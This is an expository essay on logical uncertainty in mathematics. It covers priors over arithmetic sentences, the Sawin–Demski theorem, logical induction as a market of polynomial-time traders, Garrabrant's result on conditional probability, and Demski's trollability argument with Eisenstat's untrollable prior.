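An algorithm can approach the truth about Π1 sentences by guessing 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 afterwards. But at MIRI's July 2013 workshop, Will Sawin of Princeton proved that this requirement has a bad consequence for Π2 sentences, and he and Demski wrote up the result. According to their abstract, some short true Π2 sentences must get "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities". In fact, one can prove that some true Π2 sentence gets probability exactly 0.

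Suppose P is coherent with respect to PA, gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, and has a program M that approximates it.

**False Π2 sentences get probability 0.** If "for every n there is an m with R(n, m)" is false, it fails for some n, say 17. Then "for every m, not R(17, m)" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. This contradicts the Π2 sentence, which therefore gets probability 0.

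**A true sentence also gets probability 0.** Let D be a program that has access to its own code and prints stars. Let φ be the sentence "D prints infinitely many stars", or in Π2 form, "for every n there is a step m by which D has printed n stars". D runs M on φ stage by stage. It prints its first star when M's guess falls below 1, its second when a later guess falls below 1/2, its third when a still later guess falls below 1/3, and so on.

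If D stopped printing at some point, φ would be false, so P(φ) would be 0 and M's guesses would converge to 0. A guess would eventually fall below the current threshold and D would print another star, which contradicts the assumption that D had stopped. So D never stops, and φ is true. But D can print infinitely many stars only if M's guesses fall below 1/n for every n. Since the guesses converge to P(φ), P(φ) must be 0.

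The abstract's weaker conclusion also follows from a known limit on computation. If every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 1%, one could tell true Π2 sentences from false ones by whether M's estimate settles above or below half a percent. No program can do this, even if it may revise its answer for each sentence any finite number of times.

PA proves that D prints at least one star, at least two stars, and so on, so every finite set of instances has probability 1, yet the law has probability 0. A prior designed to assign probability 1 to all true Π1 laws therefore assigns probability 0 to a true Π2 law. This also violates a condition from Hahn's workshop notes, that a sentence of length l should get at least 2^−l unless coherence forces it to 0. However, φ is an artificial sentence about M itself. The proof gives no reason to think that the twin prime conjecture would get 0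 if it were true, but doesn't rule it out.

### Which assumption to give up

The proof uses the assumption about Π1 sentences only to force the probability of false Π2 sentences down to 0. Demski's prior doesn't meet this assumption, and it gives every true Π2 sentence a positive probability, because the random process might draw that sentence first. The drawback is that its confidence in universal laws has a ceiling.

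D can run M only because M can be approximated, so the conflict disappears if we drop that requirement. Suppose we add all the true Π1 sentences to PA as axioms and run Demski's process on the result. Every true Π2 sentence is consistent with these axioms, so the process might draw it first, which gives it positive probability. No program can list the true Π1 sentences, so an algorithm would need an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts, to approximate this prior. Hutter and colleagues' prior is much harder to approximate. Even oracles for the truth of Π2 sentences, Π3 sentences or any later class would not be enough.

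The proof relies on coherence to conclude that a Π2 sentence has probability 0 when a Π1 sentence that refutes it has probability 1. Without the coherence requirement, a reasoner could assign 1 to each Π1 sentence until a counterexample turns up, and 1/2 to every other sentence. An algorithm can approximate these probabilities, and no true sentence gets 0. But this is little improvement, because the reasoner then gives a Π2 sentence even odds while being certain of something that contradicts it.

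The Π1 assumption seems the cheapest to give up, since a reasoner can do without it and keep both coherence and an algorithm.

### Truth and provability

Gaifman and Snir (1982) ran into a related trade-off much earlier, in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. They add empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic, such as H(n) for "the nth toss lands heads". All their possible worlds share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in the empirical facts. Every true sentence of pure arithmetic therefore gets probability 1, and every false one gets 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can then define the whole probability assignment.

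Gaifman and Snir get around this by classifying priors according to their values on simple combinations of empirical facts, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 doesn't". These values determine all the others. For a fair coin they are easy to compute, since each outcome of k tosses has probability 2^−k. The fair-coin prior is therefore computable by this standard, even though its values on arithmetical sentences determine which of those sentences are true.

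They also prove that priors have to become more complex to become less dogmatic. The fair-coin prior is simple and very dogmatic, because it gives probability 0 to "every toss lands heads" and to every other fixed pattern. Dogmatism also matters for agreement, because under certain general conditions, two people whose priors give probability 0 to the same sentences will, with probability 1, come to agree as the evidence grows.

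The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could work with. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Antoine Mercier, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Elijah Spiegel object that Gaifman and Snir's simple combinations contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so their priors are definable only where no mathematics is involved. One also cannot keep the shared domain of ordinary numbers and drop the Gaifman condition, because the domain implies it. If every object has a name, "something has S" is true in a world exactly when S is true of some named object.

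Mercier and colleagues therefore replace truth in the ordinary numbers with provability from PA. Their two axioms then become the two rules of coherence, and definable priors become possible. They run Lindenbaum's construction, in which every probability is 0 or 1, several times from different empirical assumptions and average the results. If one run assumes H(0), another assumes its negation, and both have equal weight, then H(0) gets probability 1/2, and learning whether it is true can change other probabilities.

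How much can an algorithm find out about such a prior? A number is computable if an algorithm can produce it to any precision one asks for. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of π, whose digits never end but which known algorithms compute as precisely as anyone likes. Weaker kinds of access are possible:

| What an algorithm can provide for every φ | Priors coherent with respect to PA |
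|---|---|
| P(φ) to any chosen precision (computable) | none |
| lower bounds that rise to P(φ) | none |
| upper bounds that fall to P(φ) | none |
| guesses that converge to P(φ), with no known error (computably approximable) | Demski's prior; the averages of Mercier and colleagues |
| no convergent guesses, and no arithmetical definition of P | any prior that meets the Gaifman condition |

One-sided bounds don't help because P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ). If an algorithm produced lower bounds that rise toward each sentence's probability, it could subtract its lower bound for "not φ" from 1 to get an upper bound for φ, and run until the two bounds on φ were close together. The prior would then be computable, but no prior that is coherent with respect to PA is computable.

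Mercier and colleagues find convergent guesses "wholly unsatisfying". Nobody knows how fast the error in these guesses shrinks, whereas statisticians usually know something about the rate for their many methods that have only long-run guarantees. Lopez-Wild argues elsewhere that a norm can't bind real reasoners if no computable reasoner could follow it. By that standard, nobody is obliged to have coherent probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement. A reasoner need not know every theorem, but if she has learned A and that A implies B, she should give B probability 1.

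## Logical induction: revising probabilities as proofs arrive

A coherent prior is the limit of an algorithm's guesses, and nobody can run an algorithm to its limit. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues instead restrict the computing time for each sentence and ask whether the guesses become good as the sentences get harder.

The Benford test uses a sequence of enormous numbers. The first is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7.6 trillion threes in it. Probably nobody will ever know the third number's first digit. But all the numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which means the share that begin with the digit d is log10(1 + 1/d). For d = 1, this is log10 2, or about 30.1%. An algorithm passes the test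 if its probability for "the nth number begins with 1" approaches log10 2 as n grows, under a time limit that is presumably far too short to compute the digit.

A program with 0.301 written into it would pass the test, so there is also a general version. It covers every class of sentences that a program can recognise quickly, that the axioms settle one way or the other, and whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. The last condition means that no quick program can pick out a subclass with a clearly different frequency of truth. The algorithm in the paper passes this version by finding such a class for each sentence and using the frequency of truth among the members it has had time to settle as its estimate. However, the algorithm is not designed to obey the rules of probability, even in the limit, so its estimates for A and not-A need not add up to 1.

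Inductive coherence has the opposite strengths. Early in 2016, MIRI asked for a single algorithm that combines the two. Logical induction, which followed later that year, does this.

### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile a program called the deductive process publishes theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

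The traders are also programs. On day n a trader outputs an order to buy or sell certain sentences, and its computing time can grow only polynomially with n. The order may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but it has to change continuously as they change. Without this requirement, a trader could win at every price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more. It then buys only when χ is true and sells only when χ is false. A continuous trader has to pass from buying to selling through some price at which it does neither.

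Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so the definition values shares in them under each plausible world. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of true or false to sentences that agrees with the theorems published so far and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

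Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

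This is the weaker test of exploitability that Eells and Hacking wanted. A bookie who has computed one distant digit of π can still win 10 cents from a logical inductor, but no polynomial-time trader can keep winning without limit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using a logical inductor's prices when one program must judge whether another will cooperate with it and has not yet found a proof either way.

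### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm works in four steps.

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial, and stop the program when it has used the time the polynomial allows. If it has not produced a valid order by then, it makes no trade that day. The list contains every polynomial-time trader, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n.
2. **Cap their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than $b in any plausible world.
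3. **Combine them.** Give the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b), and add up all the weighted orders. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the losses of the other copies can cost the combination at most $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combination could too.
4. **Find prices at which the combination can't gain.** Start from any prices for the sentences in the combined order. Raise each price by the number of shares the combination would buy and lower it by the number it would sell, but never go above $1 or below $0. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays put under it. At those prices the combination buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

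The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until the combination can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Its total gains then stay below $1, so neither the combination nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

### Why the prices converge and cohere

Suppose the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 50. A trader can buy one share each time the price is low and sell it when the price is high. The trader gains at least 10 cents per cycle and never holds more than one share, so its profits grow without bound while its possible losses stay bounded. In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence must therefore converge to a limit, P∞(φ).

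The limits must also be coherent. Suppose PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but the prices settle at 40 cents for φ, 30 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents and buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents, keeping 10 cents. If either sentence is true, the trader collects $1 on "φ or ψ" and owes $1 on that sentence. If neither is true, no share pays out. Once the deductive process has published enough to rule out the worlds where both are true, the trader can repeat this every day without risk. If "φ or ψ" costs 80 cents instead, the trader does the reverse. Similar trades push the prices of theorems to $1 and of refutable sentences to $0.

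Every logical inductor is also inductively coherent, again because a trader could otherwise exploit it. If the nth theorem of a quickly computable sequence kept costing less than 90 cents on day n, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share and waiting for the proof before buying another.

A logical inductor also learns frequencies. If a quickly computable sequence of decidable sentences φ_1, φ_2, ... looks random with frequency p, even to traders who can see the prices, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p. The inductor therefore gives "the nth number begins with 1" a probability near 0.301 for large n, under the same kind of randomness assumption as the Benford test. The theorem also fills the gap in inductive coherence for computations that output 1 in a tenth of cases. It doesn't solve Hahn's 90% problem, because it applies only to decidable sentences, and the axioms don't decide whether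 Q holds for the number c.

### What happens to the prior

A logical inductor's starting prices, its counterpart to a prior, hardly matter. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because bad prices on finitely many days give a trader only a finite profit. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, by contrast, conditioning can never raise a probability of zero.

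The limit P∞ is more like the prior MIRI was looking for. It is coherent, computably approximable and non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives positive probability to every sentence PA doesn't refute. Suppose PA doesn't refute φ but the price of φ falls towards zero. A trader with $1 can buy one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another when it reaches 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without bound, and each is worth $1 in the plausible worlds where φ is true. The logical induction criterion rules out such a trader, so the limit price must be positive.

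A stronger theorem shows that P∞ gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. So if PA is consistent, P∞ gives it positive probability even when the deductive process outputs only theorems of pure logic. One can also get a logical inductor for PA by conditioning each day's prices on PA's axioms, adding them one at a time.

Every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute also has a minimum probability, which is higher for simpler sentences. If κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, then P∞(φ) is at least C × 2^−κ, where C is the same positive constant for every sentence. For sentences about an unknown sequence of bits, P∞ never falls below a fixed fraction of the universal prior.

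Logical induction doesn't entirely remove the choice of a prior. For a sentence that PA can't settle, these theorems guarantee only that the limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its exact value may depend on the order and weights of the traders in the list. In effect, one chooses weights for trading programs instead of for sentences.

### Which requirements it meets

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen requirements from earlier work. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. These ten include coherence in the limit, approximate coherence before it, learning from frequencies, calibration, non-dogmatism, accurate beliefs about one's own current probabilities (introspection), and trust in one's future beliefs. Some of the ten hold only in the limit or with errors that may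 shrink very slowly. The algorithm fails three of the remaining five, and it is unclear whether it meets the other two.

**Gaifman inductivity** fails because the limit is coherent, approximable and non-dogmatic, and by the Sawin–Demski theorem no such probability assignment can be certain of every true Π1 law. For example, the day-n price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast-growing. But the price of "PA is consistent" settles below $1, because PA can't prove it.

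The algorithm is also **inefficient**. It finds prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". Even a faster version couldn't come with a computable deadline by which the price of each theorem gets close to $1. With such a deadline, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is too low after the deadline. No algorithm can decide provability for every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a small set of fast traders in a narrow domain, but leave open how well this would work.

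**Decision rationality** is the ability to concentrate computing time on the questions that matter for a decision. The algorithm cannot do this, so someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture still has to run the whole market.

It is unclear how well logical inductors answer questions about impossible situations. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, any statement can be derived from its negation. The probabilities a logical inductor assigns before a proof may well support sensible answers, but no theorem guarantees that they do.

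The last requirement is that old evidence should count in favour of a new theory. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and the explanation still counted as strong support. A logical inductor finds new patterns in old data as it takes more traders into account. But it finds them by trying every program, which explains little about how people invent theories.

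### Conditioning a fixed prior on proofs

A more traditional approach is to keep one prior and update it by Bayes' theorem whenever a proof arrives. Scott Garrabrant found a limit to this approach in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*. He proved that no coherent rule can assign a probability to every sentence given every consistent theory and make that probability 1 only if the theory proves the sentence.

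Let s be a sentence that logic alone doesn't settle, and let r be a sentence that is still open if s is true. Given s, either r or not-r has a probability of at most 1/2. Suppose it is r. Now add "s implies r" to the theory. This removes at least half of the probability of s and none of the probability of not-s, so the odds of s fall by at least half. If we repeat this forever with new sentences, the odds of s fall to zero. But the resulting theory doesn't refute s, because every r we chose was compatible with s and the earlier additions. So either s had probability 0 or 1 at the start, or not-s now has probability 1 without a proof.

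The limit of a logical inductor avoids this for any theory T whose axioms a program can list. If T doesn't prove φ, a program can also list the axioms of T plus not-φ. The limit gives this larger theory positive probability, so the probability of φ given T is below 1. Garrabrant's proof builds its theory from the prior's own conditional probabilities, and if no program can compute those, there may be no program that lists the theory's axioms. One reader in the post's discussion therefore doubted that a good conditional probability needs to handle such theories.

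A computable prior doesn't have this defence, and Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* how an adversary can take advantage of it. In its simplest version, due mainly to Garrabrant, the argument has four premises:

- An algorithm can compute the reasoner's probabilities.
- The probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not", though not necessarily the rest of logic.
- Every theorem of PA has positive probability.
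- When the reasoner sees a proof of a theorem, she conditions on that theorem and nothing else.

Let φ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some theorem x must have a probability of at most 1/2 given φ. Otherwise, given φ, every theorem would be above 1/2 and every refutable sentence below it, and one could use the prior to tell them apart, which no algorithm can do. Since x is a theorem, so is "φ implies x". The adversary shows the reasoner a proof of this implication, and the odds of φ fall by at least half. If each step exactly halves them, a probability of 1/2 becomes 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten steps it is about one in a thousand.

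To push her probability for φ back up, the adversary does the same with not-φ. If PA never settles φ, he can alternate between the two and move her belief up and down forever without lying. If PA settles φ, he can still make her almost certain of the wrong answer first. Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball can be cut into pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, and hearing about it may lower someone's confidence in the axiom.

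Demski's greater worry is that the reasoner could mislead herself by looking at proofs in an unlucky order. He wanted Bayesian updates so that she would respond to each proof in a way she would have endorsed beforehand. A logical inductor lacks this property, at least in its strict form, because its prices don't come from conditioning one computable prior. But its prices converge for any order in which a program publishes the theorems, because if they swung forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

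### Eisenstat's reply

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake is to ignore where her information comes from. If a person shows you only red balls from a pit, your conclusion should depend on how they chose them. Sam Eisenstat found a simple prior that takes this into account, and Demski reported it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

Eisenstat uses Demski's random process but checks only propositional consistency, which means that the kept sentences must not contradict each other by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A truth table can check this, so an algorithm can compute the probabilities to any precision. He also treats the order in which the process keeps sentences as the order in which they are revealed to the reasoner. When she sees a proof of x, she conditions on "x is the next sentence revealed", not just on "x is true". Conditioning this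 way drops the fourth premise of the trolling argument.

In the toy case with five sentences, A starts with a probability of about 0.650. This falls to 0.584 if the reasoner learns only that "A implies B" is true, and to 0.593 if she learns that this sentence is the first one revealed. The second figure assumes that the drawing continues with "A implies B" already on the list, so A can still come up next.

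More generally, any sentence φ that the revealed sentences haven't settled has a probability at least equal to its drawing weight, because it might be drawn next. An adversary can still reveal "φ implies x" for many different theorems x, each time adding a sentence, not-x, that would refute φ if drawn first. But the drawing weights sum to 1, so φ still comes first with probability at least equal to its own weight. Similarly, the probability of φ is at most 1 minus the weight of not-φ.

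The probabilities also converge. Some finite set of sentences carries nearly all the drawing weight of the sentences that are never settled. There are only finitely many ways to make the sentences in this set true or false, so new proofs eventually stop ruling out any of these ways, and the probabilities barely change after that. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually revealed, not on their order. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with respect to PA.

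This prior improves on a logical inductor by never giving an open sentence probability zero, which a logical inductor can do on any given day. But it learns very little from the revealed sentences. The drawing weights never change, so those sentences affect later probabilities only through what they rule out by propositional logic. After a million digits of π, the probability that the next one is a 7 is still whatever the drawing weights imply, even if a tenth of the digits were 7s. A long run of theorems of the same form doesn't make the next one more likely unless it is propositionally connected to them. A logical inductor learns both kinds of pattern, often long before the proofs arrive.
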